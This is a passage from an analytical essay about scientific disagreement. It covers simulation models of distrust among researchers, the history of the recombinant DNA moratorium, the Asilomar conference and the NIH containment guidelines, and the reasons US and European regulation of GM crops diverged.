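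Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner (2016), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, showed that restricting communication is seldom a good way to get temporary diversity. Zollman had set the two success rates at 50 and 50.1 percent, which makes the better option very hard to identify. With six agents running 1,000 trials each per round, the ring network's advantage over full sharing fell to about 2 percentage points when the better option succeeded 51 percent of the time, and effectively vanished at 53 percent. With 100 agents and Zollman's original success rates, full sharing led to the right answer in 99.12 percent of simulations and the ring in all of them, but the ring took 1,977 rounds on average instead of 20. Larger groups or more trials per round gave the same accuracy much sooner. Rosenstock and colleagues still consider the value of temporary diversity a robust finding. *Maintaining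 Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* extends the idea to teams in general and argues that many aids to group problem solving work by keeping several solutions under consideration for longer.

The usual historical example is weaker than the theory. Philosophers have often cited a 1954 study in which the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer examined 1,180 people and found no bacteria in their stomachs. The study supposedly persuaded doctors to abandon the idea that bacteria cause ulcers, which Robin Warren and Barry Marshall vindicated in the 1980s. In *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021) searched 162 English-language papers on the causes of ulcers from the decade before Palmer's study. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, so the idea had apparently been neglected well before he published.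 They add that when a flawed study circulates widely, more people also have a chance to notice the flaw.

*The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds* (Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2017) adds evidence from real teams, the editors of more than 230,000 English Wikipedia articles on politics, social issues and science. The researchers estimated each editor's politics from how much text the editor had contributed to articles on American conservatism and liberalism, and defined a team's polarization as the variance of its members' scores. Articles by more polarized teams tended to be better, even after the researchers allowed for length, number of edits and editors' experience. A one-unit rise in polarization multiplied the odds of a higher quality rating by about 19 for political articles and about 2 for the other two subjects.

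The figure for politics is less dramatic than it looks. Scores ran from −1 to +1, so one unit of variance is the difference between a team of identical editors and one split evenly between the two extremes. The variance across all editors of political articles was only 0.04. If the regression used the variance unscaled, as the description suggests, a rise of 0.04 would increase the odds by about 12 percent. The measures were also rough. Editors' scores correlated at only 0.35 with the party loyalties that 28 Americans reported in a survey, and the software that rated the articles on a six-grade scale chose the correct grade 63 percent of the time. Editors also chose their own articles, so people willing to work with political opponents may simply be better editors.

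The articles' discussion pages suggest why mixed teams might do better. These polarized teams argued at greater length, used more varied language, were less abusive and cited Wikipedia's rules more often. Balance seemed to matter, since lone editors who challenged a like-minded group often got into bitter fights and were banned. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (2023) likewise treats ideological division among the editors of Serbian Wikipedia as a possible strength. But Shi and colleagues also found that polarized teams discussed a narrower range of topics. In a technology debate, such teams might examine the disputed hazard more closely but overlook other questions.

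Wikipedia has only one article on each subject, so editors who disagree must settle on a shared text under common rules, and moderators can undo edits or lock a page. Researchers who distrust each other, however, can usually publish in different journals and cite their own side, unless something brings them together, such as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents design a study jointly. Division is most likely to be productive when the question is hard enough that an early consensus could easily be wrong, the sides are reasonably balanced, and each side keeps gathering evidence and still has to answer the other's results. Prolonged disagreement also does harm outside the field, since *How the structure of scientific communities could affect the public uptake* (2025) cites studies in which people were slightly less likely to believe scientific findings when they thought scientists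 disagreed.

### What the models leave out

Weatherall (2025) defends these models as a good fit for science because their agents gather uncertain data, want the truth, and connect evidence to belief in reasonable ways. These traits make the agents' division more surprising, but they do not show that distrust caused any particular division among real scientists. Lyme specialists may discount one another's work because they disagree about how much a doctor's clinical experience should count against a randomised trial, and the simulations include no such dispute over methods. To show that distrust played a part, a historian would need evidence that researchers rejected studies because of who had produced them and would have accepted similar results from their own side.

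Researchers also cannot use the models to find a safe level of mistrust for a real field, because nobody knows how to measure m in a laboratory or a journal. Rosenstock and colleagues make the same objection to using the models to choose a communication network. The best network depends on facts that the field's researchers are still trying to discover, including how much better one option is than the other.

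For debates about technology, the largest omission is that the agents know from the start which two options they are comparing. They never have to think of a new hazard, find money to study it, or decide whether to publish an awkward result.

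## What did treating recombinant DNA as a laboratory containment problem settle, and what did it leave out?

The biologists who first joined DNA from different species had no data on what might go wrong, unlike the simulated doctors in O'Connor and Weatherall's model. They had to imagine the dangers and then decide which worries to act on.

### From a telephone call to a pause

In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and his graduate student Janet Mertz planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus, into the bacterium *E. coli* to study how the virus's genes work. SV40 causes tumours in hamsters, and *E. coli* lives in the human gut. When Mertz described the plan at a summer course in New York State, her instructor, Robert Pollack, feared that escaped bacteria could spread cancer-causing genes through the population, and he telephoned Berg on 28 June to object. *Asilomar and Recombinant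 DNA* (Fredrickson 1991), a history by the official who later oversaw the American rules, quotes Pollack describing such research as a "pre-Hiroshima condition". Berg was indignant, but he consulted colleagues and that autumn postponed the experiment, which his laboratory never performed.

Mertz was already worried about how people might use gene manipulation. As a student at MIT, she had heard the biologist Ethan Signer lecture on its possible uses in therapy, eugenics and war. Yi (2025) reports in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* that she had not seriously considered infection until Pollack raised it, and that she dropped the project because she did not want to help develop genetic engineering.

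One experiment had therefore raised the questions of whether the bacteria could make people ill and who should decide how to use the power to alter genes. When about eighty people debated Berg's plans at a summer school in Sicily that year, they spent the evening discussing ethics. *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025) quotes a journalist's account that Berg "would have preferred to discuss the problem in terms of health hazards".

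In the 1950s several million people received polio vaccine contaminated with SV40, and the available records did not suggest any change in their cancer rates. About 100 scientists reviewed this and other evidence in January 1973 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast, and found no proof that any known virus caused cancer in people. Berg then had his own staff tested for antibodies to SV40. Yi reports that all of them had been exposed, though none had fallen ill. Ordinary laboratory practice was evidently not preventing staff from being exposed to the virus.

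Stanley Cohen at Stanford and Herbert Boyer at the University of California, San Francisco, soon made the technique much easier. They used an enzyme that cuts DNA so that its ends stick to any other DNA cut the same way, and grew the joined DNA in *E. coli*. When Boyer described the result at a conference in June 1973, participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to examine the hazards. Meanwhile, scientists were telephoning Berg for materials. According to *An Absolute Good?* (2025), a history of the episode in the magazine Distillations, callers would describe "some kind of horror experiment" but had not thought about the dangers at all.

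In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues, including Cohen and Boyer, published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxin genes they did not already have. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. The signatories also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, to write guidelines, and called for an international meeting. Laboratories around the world observed the resulting moratorium until the meeting took place.

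### How containment worked

About 150 scientists met at Asilomar from 24 to 27 February 1975 to decide whether to end the pause. The experiments that might be dangerous were also the ones most likely to show whether the danger was real, so the scientists chose to let most work resume behind barriers, with stronger barriers for experiments that seemed riskier. Berg and his fellow organisers David Baltimore, Sydney Brenner, Richard Roblin and Maxine Singer set out the scheme in the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, published that June.

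Physical containment uses equipment, such as safety cabinets and filters, and working rules, such as a ban on eating, to keep organisms inside the laboratory. Biological containment makes the organisms unfit to live anywhere else. Researchers can use a weakened strain of bacteria that dies outside the laboratory, and carry the new gene on a piece of DNA, called a vector, that cannot move into other bacteria. Brenner championed this idea at Asilomar, where one group of specialists worked late into the night and had sketched out a safer vector by morning.

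The two kinds of barrier multiply each other's effect. If a litre of culture holds a trillion bacteria and the physical barriers let out one in a million, a million escape. If only one in a hundred million of those can survive outdoors, the chance that any survive is about 1 percent. This calculation holds only if the two barriers fail independently, and it ignores genes that pass from a dying bacterium to a hardier one.

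The organisers defined four levels of estimated risk and matched experiments to each.

| Estimated risk | Main physical safeguards | Example of an experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature |
| Low | No pipetting by mouth, restricted access, cabinets for work that produces spray | Putting frog DNA into the safest available bacteria |
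| Moderate | Gloves, filtered vacuum lines, low air pressure so that air flows inward | Putting mammal DNA into bacteria of demonstrated safety |
| High | Airlocks, showers on leaving, treatment of exhaust air and waste | Making a virulent human pathogen resistant to another useful antibiotic |

They wanted scientists to postpone a few experiments, including work with toxin genes or the most dangerous pathogens, and cultures of more than 10 litres that could make harmful products.

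The rankings were informed guesses. Mammal DNA, for example, ranked as riskier than frog DNA because it seemed more likely to contain hidden viruses that could infect people. The organisers expected to move experiments up or down as knowledge improved. They also wrote that little was known about how laboratory bacteria survive outside the lab, and that molecular biologists did not usually study this. They asked for research with specialists in infection and ecology.

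Scientists who disagreed about the danger could accept this scheme because it gave the alarmed ones barriers and let the unworried ones resume work under rules that might soon loosen. Only four or five people voted against it in the final vote, among them Cohen and the geneticists James Watson and Joshua Lederberg. But there was less agreement than the vote suggested. Ephraim Anderson, a British expert on intestinal infections, thought that hardly anyone present had experience with dangerous germs. He told Fredrickson that he had voted in favour only because he had not had time to consider all the issues.

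Dissenters could still change the result. Andrew Lewis, an NIH virologist, was the only member of the working group on animal viruses who wanted to wait for safer vectors before putting viral DNA into bacteria. A day after he submitted his minority report, the group endorsed biological as well as physical containment for such experiments.

A new NIH advisory committee adopted the Asilomar scheme as interim rules the day after the conference, then spent more than a year on permanent guidelines. Peterson (2010), in *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*, names four biologists who led a petition against the first draft because they thought it too weak. One of them, David Botstein, had taken part at Asilomar. A different subcommittee rewrote the draft, and on 23 June 1976 the NIH issued the guidelines, which graded physical containment from P1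 to P4. Scientists with NIH grants risked losing their funding if they broke the rules, but companies did not have to follow them.

Compliance with the NIH rules was uneven. In January 1977 a researcher in San Francisco began cloning rat insulin genes with a vector the NIH had not yet certified. Yi reports that the laboratory learned of the breach on 4 February, went on working with the clones for a time, and eventually destroyed them. An observer in Boyer's laboratory wrote that among young scientists racing to clone insulin "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules". The written safeguards are therefore poor evidence of how carefully everyone worked.

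### What the organisers kept off the agenda

Baltimore opened the Asilomar conference by ruling out discussion of two subjects, the genetic engineering of human beings and biological warfare. He thought the ethics and politics of human genetic engineering could obscure the technical discussion. Cobb quotes him calling recombinant DNA "possibly the most potent technology for biological warfare" and then saying that the meeting was not designed to deal with the question.

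One working group had recommended an international treaty to prohibit the construction of genetically altered microbes for any military purpose. The organisers left this out of their draft. When a participant asked why, Baltimore answered that people at the meeting disagreed about whether it was a practical question or a philosophical one about freedom of inquiry. Berg then offered a compromise statement that some experiments should not be done with any containment available at the time. This did not address weapons, because people who build weapons intend to release them.

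The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development and stockpiling of biological weapons, came into force a month after Asilomar. In 1980 its members agreed that it covered recombinant DNA. By then the Soviet Union had spent several years running a secret programme, begun before Asilomar, to apply the technique to weapons. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, note that the treaty has no provisions for verification. A sentence from the Asilomar conference would hardly have stopped a secret programme that already existed, but serious discussion of weapons there might have alerted more biologists to the problem. Cobb notes that Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist who had helped persuade President Nixon to abandon American biological weapons, was absent, and finds no sign that anyone considered inviting him.

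The organisers also kept commercial control out of the discussion. In November 1974, during the pause, Stanford applied for a patent on the technique that Cohen and Boyer had developed. Two of their co-authors, John Morrow and Robert Helling, refused to sign papers giving up a claim to the invention. Morrow wrote to Berg about it a month before Asilomar. Stanford scientists and administrators met to discuss how the application would look while some of them were urging colleagues to "go slow". Berg worried that publicity about the patent might derail the discussion of safety. At the conference, Helling asked Cohen about the application, but Cohen would not discuss it.

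Cohen later argued that the patent could promote safety, because Stanford intended to require companies that licensed the technique to follow the NIH guidelines. This was reasonable, since no law obliged companies to do so. But the patent also gave Stanford a financial interest in the technology it proposed to regulate. Boyer co-founded Genentech in April 1976 to commercialize the technique.

Berg chose the participants, almost all of them for their scientific expertise. The French biologist Philippe Kourilsky, who attended and voted against the final statement, regretted the absence of ecologists. Science for the People, an organisation of left-wing scientists, sent an open letter arguing that molecular biologists could not regulate the field wisely on their own and that the pause should continue until the public had a say. Copies went round the hall, but nobody formally discussed the letter.

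The organisers were only partly responsible for the absence of these critics. They did not invite Signer, who wanted to talk about eugenics and control over research. Berg apparently invited Jonathan Beckwith, a member of Science for the People, but he did not come. Another member, Jonathan King, later said it would have been "a set-up" to have one left-wing scientist among 150 participants.

The organisers narrowed the subject mainly because they needed an agreement by noon on the fourth day. Baltimore warned participants that if they could not reach one, there was nobody else to turn to. On the last evening, lawyers described the lawsuits that might follow an accident and predicted that government would want a say. Fredrickson writes that this made the scientists more determined to show they could finish what they had started.

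The best-known critic of these choices is Sheldon Krimsky, who wrote *Genetic Alchemy*, a 1982 history of the controversy. According to Fredrickson, Krimsky objected to the choice of participants, the unclear decision-making, the limits on discussion, the lack of public participation and the control of dissent. He suggested asking health organisations to nominate experts on infectious disease, and approaching environmental and workplace safety groups. Krimsky admitted that the organisers might then have lost control of the issues. More experts on infection would have helped to answer the question the organisers had already chosen, but Signer and his allies would have asked a different one, and it is much less clear that 150 people could have settled it in four days.

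### Cambridge and Congress

Public discussion went beyond the organisers' agenda. Newspapers had been writing about redesigning human beings since the 1960s, and *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* describes how people often saw recombinant DNA research as the first step towards doing so. In 1975 the *New York Times* reported that the idea of genetic engineering, with its prospect of "armies of obedient slaves", had moved a long step closer to reality.

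In 1976 Harvard's plans for a laboratory at P3, the second-highest level of containment, reached the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts. Mayor Alfred Vellucci warned of incurable diseases and invoked Dr Frankenstein. Maxine Singer came from the NIH to explain the guidelines, and the first hearing lasted until one in the morning. Two weeks later the council voted to halt research at the P3 and P4 levels. The halt lasted three months according to Distillations, but six according to Park and Thacher (1977) in *Dealing With Experts*.

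The council also created a review board of residents with no professional stake in the research, including a nurse, a social worker, two physicians, a businessman and an engineer. The board met for more than four months, heard at least 75 hours of testimony, and staged a debate between Baltimore and George Wald, a Nobel laureate who opposed the research. It recommended allowing the work under the NIH guidelines, with extra requirements. Laboratories would have to monitor whether organisms escaped, the city would have its own biohazards committee, and local studies would look for health effects. The council put these recommendations into a 1977 ordinance, the first American city law on recombinant DNA.

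Krimsky, who served on the board, wrote that some members doubted claims of safety because scientists had derived them from analogy, evolutionary theory and a narrow set of data. They also doubted that tests under ideal conditions would hold in a working laboratory. These objections were sound, and the board reached them without adopting either side's conclusion. But like the Asilomar organisers, it treated recombinant DNA as a containment problem. Its instructions were to consider public health, and it called for a wider social and ethical debate without attempting one. The residents asked the same question as the scientists and reached similar answers, though they wanted more monitoring.

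Park and Thacher, who belonged to Science for the People, wanted the board to also ask who would profit from the technology and who would bear the risk. They advised the public to judge experts partly by their views on technology, their financial interests and their record of helping working people. Checking for conflicts of interest made sense, and Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist on the NIH committee, had warned that people might see the scientists who drafted the guidelines as having a stake in them. But when readers in Kahan's experiments judged experts by their politics, they came to opposite conclusions about nanotechnology. Park and Thacher conceded that politically progressive experts would not necessarily be more reliable on technical matters.

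Scientists were suspicious too. Sidney Udenfriend, another member of the NIH committee, feared that if non-scientists could question one area of research, "we'll open ourselves up to all kinds of things". By 1977 Berg was complaining of hysteria and distrust, and Watson called the moratorium "a silly emotional response". Camps seemed to be forming. Opponents linked infection, patents and the priorities of medicine, while scientists treated questions about any one of these issues as an attack on all research.

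Critics also disputed the promised benefits. A statement in the record of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Science Policy Implications of DNA Recombinant Molecule Research* (1977) argued that pig insulin could treat most diabetics, and that collecting more pig pancreases would be safer than risking *E. coli* that made insulin inside people's guts.

Members of Congress had introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA by 1978. Richard Ottinger of New York proposed fines of up to $50,000 and imprisonment for breaking the guidelines. Senator Edward Kennedy wanted an 11-member national commission, with a majority of non-scientists, to license and regulate laboratories. Some scientists and drug companies that had opposed legislation came to support it because they hoped a national law would override local ones like Cambridge's. Others lobbied hard against it, and Berg told Congress that controls on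 the content and methods of research would discourage young scientists. Kennedy withdrew his support for his own bill in 1978, and the campaign for legislation faded. Companies continued to follow the guidelines voluntarily.

### How the controversy ended

Evidence, negotiation between the parties, decisions by authorities and loss of interest all helped end the controversy over recombinant DNA.

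In 1977 the NIH sponsored a meeting at Falmouth, Massachusetts, to assess the risks of *E. coli* K-12, the strain most laboratories used. Participants judged it very unlikely that inserting foreign genes would turn K-12 into a dangerous gut pathogen. Fredrickson writes that one working group at Asilomar had made similar calculations, but that the debate had moved too fast for people to absorb them. Anderson and another British bacteriologist, William Smith, had also given K-12 to people by mouth and reported that it was unlikely to pass its genes to other gut bacteria. With more time, or more specialists in infection, the Asilomar participants might have been less worried about K-12.

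The Falmouth conclusion also did not establish that recombinant DNA was safe, because it left open whether a harmful gene could move from K-12 into a hardier bacterium. Later studies gave critics reasons to keep raising the question. The microbiologist Stuart Levy found that deliberately weakened strains survived in people in greater numbers than expected. He had not tested whether their genes could pass to the bacteria that live without oxygen, which make up most of the bacteria in the human gut. Curtiss, who had developed the weakened strains and supported the research, himself alerted the NIH to their unexpected survival, even though this evidence helped the critics.

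Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of the NIH ran the most direct test. They put DNA from polyoma, a virus that infects mice and can cause tumours in rodents, into *E. coli* and tested whether exposed mice became infected. Living bacteria carrying the viral DNA did not infect the mice, but some preparations of the recombinant DNA outside bacteria did. Supporters of looser rules emphasised the first result. Barbara Rosenberg and Lee Simon argued in *Nature* in December 1979 that the experiments were evidence of danger rather than safety.

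The choice between the two readings depends partly on what a person feared. The experiments were reassuring for someone worried that escaped bacteria would spread a virus, but less so for someone worried that the technique might give viral DNA a new route into the body. The experiments also tested only one virus in a few kinds of animal. Rowe sat on the NIH committee that advised on the rules, which does not make the results wrong but gave critics some reason to want an independent group to repeat the work.

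The NIH had begun to relax the guidelines in late 1978. One reason, according to Yi, was the discovery of introns, stretches of DNA that interrupt the genes of animals and plants. Animal cells cut these stretches out of the gene's working copy, but bacteria cannot, so bacteria that pick up a random piece of animal DNA usually can't make the protein it codes for. This is good evidence against accidents with natural DNA, but it doesn't apply to genes that people design to work in bacteria, such as the artificial insulin gene built by Genentech. Its scientists built the gene partly to avoid the guidelines, which were stricter for natural human DNA, and announced in 1978 that bacteria had made human insulin from it.

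In September 1979 the advisory committee voted to exempt most experiments with E. coli K-12, and in January 1980 the NIH moved nearly all recombinant DNA research to the lowest level of containment. Some of the Asilomar organisers then wanted to abolish the committee and make the remaining rules voluntary. LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who joined the committee in 1976, confirms in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that the NIH kept the committee and loosened the rules further, but kept them mandatory. Imperiale and Casadevall likewise state that institutions with NIH funding must still follow the rules, contrary to a report in Distillations that they became voluntary in 1981.

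Wright (2016) argues in *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy* that the interests of governments, companies and scientists ended the controversy, rather than evidence. The timing partly supports her. Most of the molecular biologists at a conference in June 1977 declared that the early warnings had been exaggerated, more than two years before Rosenberg and Simon disputed the polyoma results. By then companies were investing, universities were seeking patents and Congress was threatening regulation, so scientists had strong reasons to want the matter closed. When the committee voted for the exemption, nobody had yet run several of the experiments that critics wanted, such as tests of gene transfer from ordinary rather than weakened *E. coli*.

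Britain, where trade unions had seats on the advisory group, offers a partial comparison. British policy differed from American policy between 1976 and 1978, but the two then converged as both governments loosened their rules. Commercial competition may have overcome the unions' doubts, as Wright's argument suggests, or regulators in both countries may have been responding to the same reassuring evidence. Interests can help explain why officials stopped asking for more tests when they did, but not why the feared illnesses did not appear afterwards.

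Walters defends the whole process, arguing that caution was prudent in 1975 because nobody had a firm basis for estimating the harm, even though the work turned out to pose no unique danger. He estimates that Asilomar and the guidelines delayed research by two or three years at most. He thinks the main fault of the 1976 guidelines was that they had no clear procedure for revision, so proposals to change them looked like attempts to evade them. By early 1979 even Singer, one of the first to urge caution, thought the guidelines were loosening too slowly.

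### Fifty years of experience

In February 1978 Berg drafted, but never published, a new letter reporting that more than 250 studies had given "no indication of harm to humans or the environment". The absence of harm was weak evidence then, because the experiments had been contained and a slow disease such as cancer might take decades to appear. The evidence became stronger as containment was relaxed. By 1980 the NIH was funding more than 1,000 recombinant DNA projects, nearly all of them soon at the lowest level of containment, and factories later grew altered bacteria in large quantities. Each year without an epidemic made it less plausible that only the safeguards had kept ordinary experiments with E. coli K-12 from starting one.

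This experience covers only the kinds of experiments people did, mostly with hosts chosen because they were relatively harmless. It does not show that every use of the technique is harmless, and it has little bearing on biological weapons. It also does not establish what happens when people release modified organisms on purpose. The *Summary Statement* acknowledged that large-scale use in agriculture might cause serious problems, and governments wrote separate rules for modified crops in open fields.

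Scientists marked the fiftieth anniversary of Asilomar in 2025 with a new conference and a series of reassessments. Imperiale and Casadevall consider the early fears "greatly overstated" but call the guidelines a remarkable success because they let people learn about the risks and adjust. Baltimore told Distillations that things would have been much worse if the scientists had not acted. Yi is more critical and describes how commercial ambitions increasingly shaped a field whose leaders had limited their public discussion to safety.

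The historian Luis Campos, who organised the anniversary conference, told Distillations that he values how participants disagreed and changed their positions. Watson signed the 1974 letter and soon regretted it, while Berg and Singer moved more slowly from caution towards looser rules. These shifts make the scientists' dispute look more like an ordinary disagreement than a division into fixed sides, though most of the shifts favoured their research.

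Cobb adds that most molecular biologists took no part in the debate, so the views expressed at Asilomar may not represent the field. Cobb also notes that historians have still not studied how Berg chose the participants in 1975. Scientists have nonetheless treated the meeting as a model, and in 2010 researchers met at the same conference centre to discuss geoengineering.

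## Why did the United States and Europe regulate GM crops so differently?

Biologists could keep engineered bacteria inside a laboratory, but farmers have to plant crops outdoors. By the early 1980s researchers wanted to test engineered organisms in fields, and governments had to decide whether these organisms needed laws of their own. Before anyone was selling a GM crop, American officials had concluded that existing laws were mostly enough, while the European Community had concluded that new ones were needed.

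The American approach is called product-based regulation because a product's traits and use determine whether the rules apply. The European approach is process-based, meaning that the rules apply because of how the product was made. Under purely product-based rules, a potato with too much natural toxin is a problem whether its breeder used recombinant DNA or crossed two old varieties. Purely process-based rules require special approval only for the recombinant potato, even if its traits are ordinary.

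### How each frame became law

In 1984 a federal judge stopped University of California scientists from spraying potato plants with bacteria altered to reduce frost damage. The activist Jeremy Rifkin had sued because the NIH approved the test without properly assessing its environmental effects. Young companies also faced a confusing set of laws that Congress had written before biotechnology existed. The Christian Science Monitor, in *Biotech companies 'flash a thumbs-up' on US guidelines*, reported that the industry warned Washington of "regulatory quicksand". The White House set up a working group in the spring of 1984, and its conclusions became the Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology* (1986).

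The working group wanted to protect health and the environment without holding back an "infant industry". It decided that existing laws on food, drugs, pesticides and plant pests would mostly be adequate, with extra requirements for certain microbes. Officials regarded genetic engineering as a more precise extension of older breeding methods. They also noted that existing laws could take effect at once, while a single new law would have had to cover everything from vaccines to maize. The NIH had gradually relaxed its laboratory guidelines, and they expected rules for commercial products to evolve the same way. The White House statement (Reagan Library, 1986) called biotechnology a future "major industrial force" in which the United States led the world.

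The American system was never purely product-based, because the way an organism was made helped determine whether an agency reviewed it. The Department of Agriculture required a permit to ship or release "regulated articles", which were engineered organisms containing DNA from a plant pest. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reviewed microbes that combined genes from different genera.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) came closer to the pure version in 1992. Open Casebook's *FDA 1992 GRAS Strategy* explains that the agency would presume genetically engineered foods were "generally recognized as safe", a legal status that exempts an ingredient from approval as a food additive. Companies did not have to submit a food for review before selling it, though the FDA's *New Plant Variety Regulatory Information* describes a voluntary consultation in which they can settle safety questions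 with the agency first.

This policy is closely tied to the idea of substantial equivalence. Scientists compare the nutrients, natural toxins and known allergens in the new food with those in its conventional counterpart. If the two match except for the introduced trait, regulators concentrate on that trait and treat the rest as ordinary food. The method is practical because nobody can test a whole food like a drug, since a rat cannot eat a hundred times its normal amount of potatoes. But the comparison can detect differences only in what someone chose to measure, and someone must still decide how large a difference matters.

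European governments had another reason to write new law, because differing national laws could have divided the common market. Denmark had already passed its own gene technology act in 1986. The Council of the European Communities adopted *Council Directive 90/220/EEC* (1990) to regulate the deliberate release of genetically modified organisms (GMOs). According to its Ecolex entry, the directive aimed to bring national laws closer together and to protect health and the environment. Anyone who wanted to release a GMO, in a field trial or by selling it, first needed official consent based on a risk assessment.

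The directive defined a GMO as an organism whose genetic material had been altered in a way that does not happen through mating or natural recombination. Taken literally, this would have included many familiar crops, since breeders had for decades used radiation and chemicals to cause mutations. The directive exempted those older methods.

Regulators can reasonably use the method as a trigger for regulation, because when they do not know which traits will cause trouble, novelty is a simple way to identify the organisms they know least about. But unfamiliar methods do not necessarily produce the most unpredictable plants. In 2008 Rita Batista and colleagues found that mutation breeding had changed the activity of more genes in rice than inserting a gene had, in every case they studied. Such changes are not necessarily harmful, but the result makes it hard to justify exempting mutation breeding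 on the grounds that it is predictable. Long experience with the older crops is a better reason for the exemption.

### One sugar beet in two systems

Suppose that in 1995 a company wants to sell a sugar beet that survives a common weedkiller. The company takes a gene from a soil bacterium and inserts it using *Agrobacterium*, a microbe that causes plant disease and naturally transfers DNA into plants. A competitor produces the same tolerance by soaking seeds in a chemical that causes mutations and keeping the plants that survive spraying.

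| Stage | United States | European Community |
|---|---|---|
| Field trial of the beet with the inserted gene | The Department of Agriculture oversees it because the beet carries plant-pest DNA | A national authority must consent because the beet is a GMO |
| Safety as food | The company compares it with ordinary beet and may consult the FDA | The company includes evidence on health in its application |
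| Permission to grow and sell it | The Department of Agriculture decides whether it poses a plant-pest risk, and the EPA must approve the weedkiller for use on it | One country supports the application, others may object, and objections lead to a vote |
| The beet with the chemical mutation | No permit, but the same food and weedkiller rules | No consent under the directive, but ordinary seed, food and weedkiller rules |

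American regulators start by asking whether a GM beet differs from other beet in a way that matters, so the company measures sugar and natural toxins and checks whether the new protein resembles a known allergen. European regulators start by asking what effects inserting the gene and releasing the plant might have. The company has to describe where the new DNA sits, whether it stays there over generations, and whether pollen could carry it to wild beet. In practice the tests overlap, since American officials have also considered whether a crop might become a weed.

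The larger difference is in who can block GM beet. In the United States, separate agencies each answer a narrow technical question, and none of them decides whether the country wants the crop. In Europe, every national government reviews the application.

Both systems are poorly matched to the hazard. The mutated beet can pass its tolerance to wild relatives as easily as the engineered one, and resistant weeds are as likely to evolve if farmers spray it with the same weedkiller year after year. Yet neither system requires a special environmental review for it. The American rules also depend on how the engineered beet was made. If the company had shot the gene into the plant on tiny metal particles and used no plant-pest DNA, the Department of Agriculture would not have required a permit, although the beet would behave in the same way.

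### The European break, 1996 to 1999

According to EU Monitor's *Directive 1990/220* (1990), member states had until October 1991 to put the directive into national law. There were local protests, especially in Germany, but no Europe-wide dispute for several years. In February 1996 the British supermarket chains Sainsbury's and Safeway began selling a clearly labelled paste made from GM tomatoes. It was cheaper than the ordinary kind and sold well.

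On 20 March 1996 the British government announced that bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, had probably caused a fatal brain disease in ten people. Ministers had told the public for years that beef was safe. BSE had nothing to do with genetic engineering, but it gave Europeans a recent example of officials being wrong about food safety and of a danger that took years to appear.

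Two weeks later the European Commission approved imports of soya that the American company Monsanto had engineered to survive its weedkiller Roundup. Bauer and Gaskell's *Researching the public sphere of biotechnology* treats two events together as a watershed, the arrival of the first cargo in late 1996 and Scottish researchers' announcement in February 1997 of the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep. American exporters had mixed GM beans with ordinary ones, and European law did not yet require a label. Soya is an ingredient in many processed foods, so shoppers had no practical way to avoid the new beans.

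Supermarkets responded before most governments. The British frozen-food chain Iceland announced in 1998 that it would remove GM ingredients from its own-brand products, and Sainsbury's, Tesco and Marks & Spencer followed in 1999. These companies gave up little by removing GM soya, which did not make a biscuit noticeably cheaper or better, and keeping it would have let a competitor advertise biscuits without it. Supermarkets also stopped selling the GM tomato paste.

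Approvals stopped without any formal ban. Under the directive, a disputed crop needed the support of enough national governments, and no disputed crop got that support after October 1998. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg said they would block new approvals until the Community had stricter rules for labelling and tracing GMOs. A new directive replaced the 1990 one in October 2002, and laws on labelling and traceability followed in 2003. The halt ended in May 2004, when the Commission approved an insect-resistant sweet maize. The United States, Canada and Argentina had complained to the World Trade Organization, where a panel ruled in 2006 that the halt had caused undue delay. The panel did not rule on whether GM foods were safe.

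The break therefore came ten to thirteen years after the American framework and six to nine years after the European directive. Governments fixed their frames before GM crops reached the market, but the European public divided at about the time the products arrived, when researchers had already run years of field trials. This timing matters for the hypothesis that early camps harm safety, because any damage the European camps did to the study of hazards should be visible mainly after 1996.

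### Four explanations and the facts that trouble them

Any explanation has to account for why Europeans accepted medicines made with genetic modification. They have injected human insulin from genetically modified microbes since the 1980s with little protest, and *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026) uses it as a familiar example of the technology. European medicines law is also process-based in one respect, because since 1995 it has sent every drug made with recombinant DNA to a central European agency for assessment. So neither the technique nor a law that singles it out is enough to cause public opposition.

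The science studies scholar Sheila Jasanoff attributes the difference to political culture. In *Designs on Nature* (2005) she compared the United States, Britain and Germany, and argued that each country has its own accepted ways of testing public knowledge claims. Americans tend to fight over evidence in courts and agencies, the British rely more on trusted individuals, and Germans look for agreement among representative institutions. American politics, in her account, treated biotechnology mainly as a source of products, while British politics paid more attention to the process. This helps explain the choices of 1986 and 1990, and why BSE was so damaging in Britain, where policy depended heavily on trust in particular experts. It explains the speed of the split less well, because political cultures change slowly, while British shoppers went from buying GM tomato paste to rejecting it in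 about three years.

Another explanation focuses on the category "GMO". The term covers soya that tolerates weedkiller, cotton that needs less insecticide and papaya that resists a virus, so a complaint about any one of them counts against all. Campaigners against pesticides, for instance, opposed cotton and maize carrying a gene from the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* for a protein that kills certain insects. These crops could reduce spraying, which the campaigners wanted, but they were GMOs. Concerns about patents, corporate power and food safety also became a package, as one would expect when opponents form a camp.

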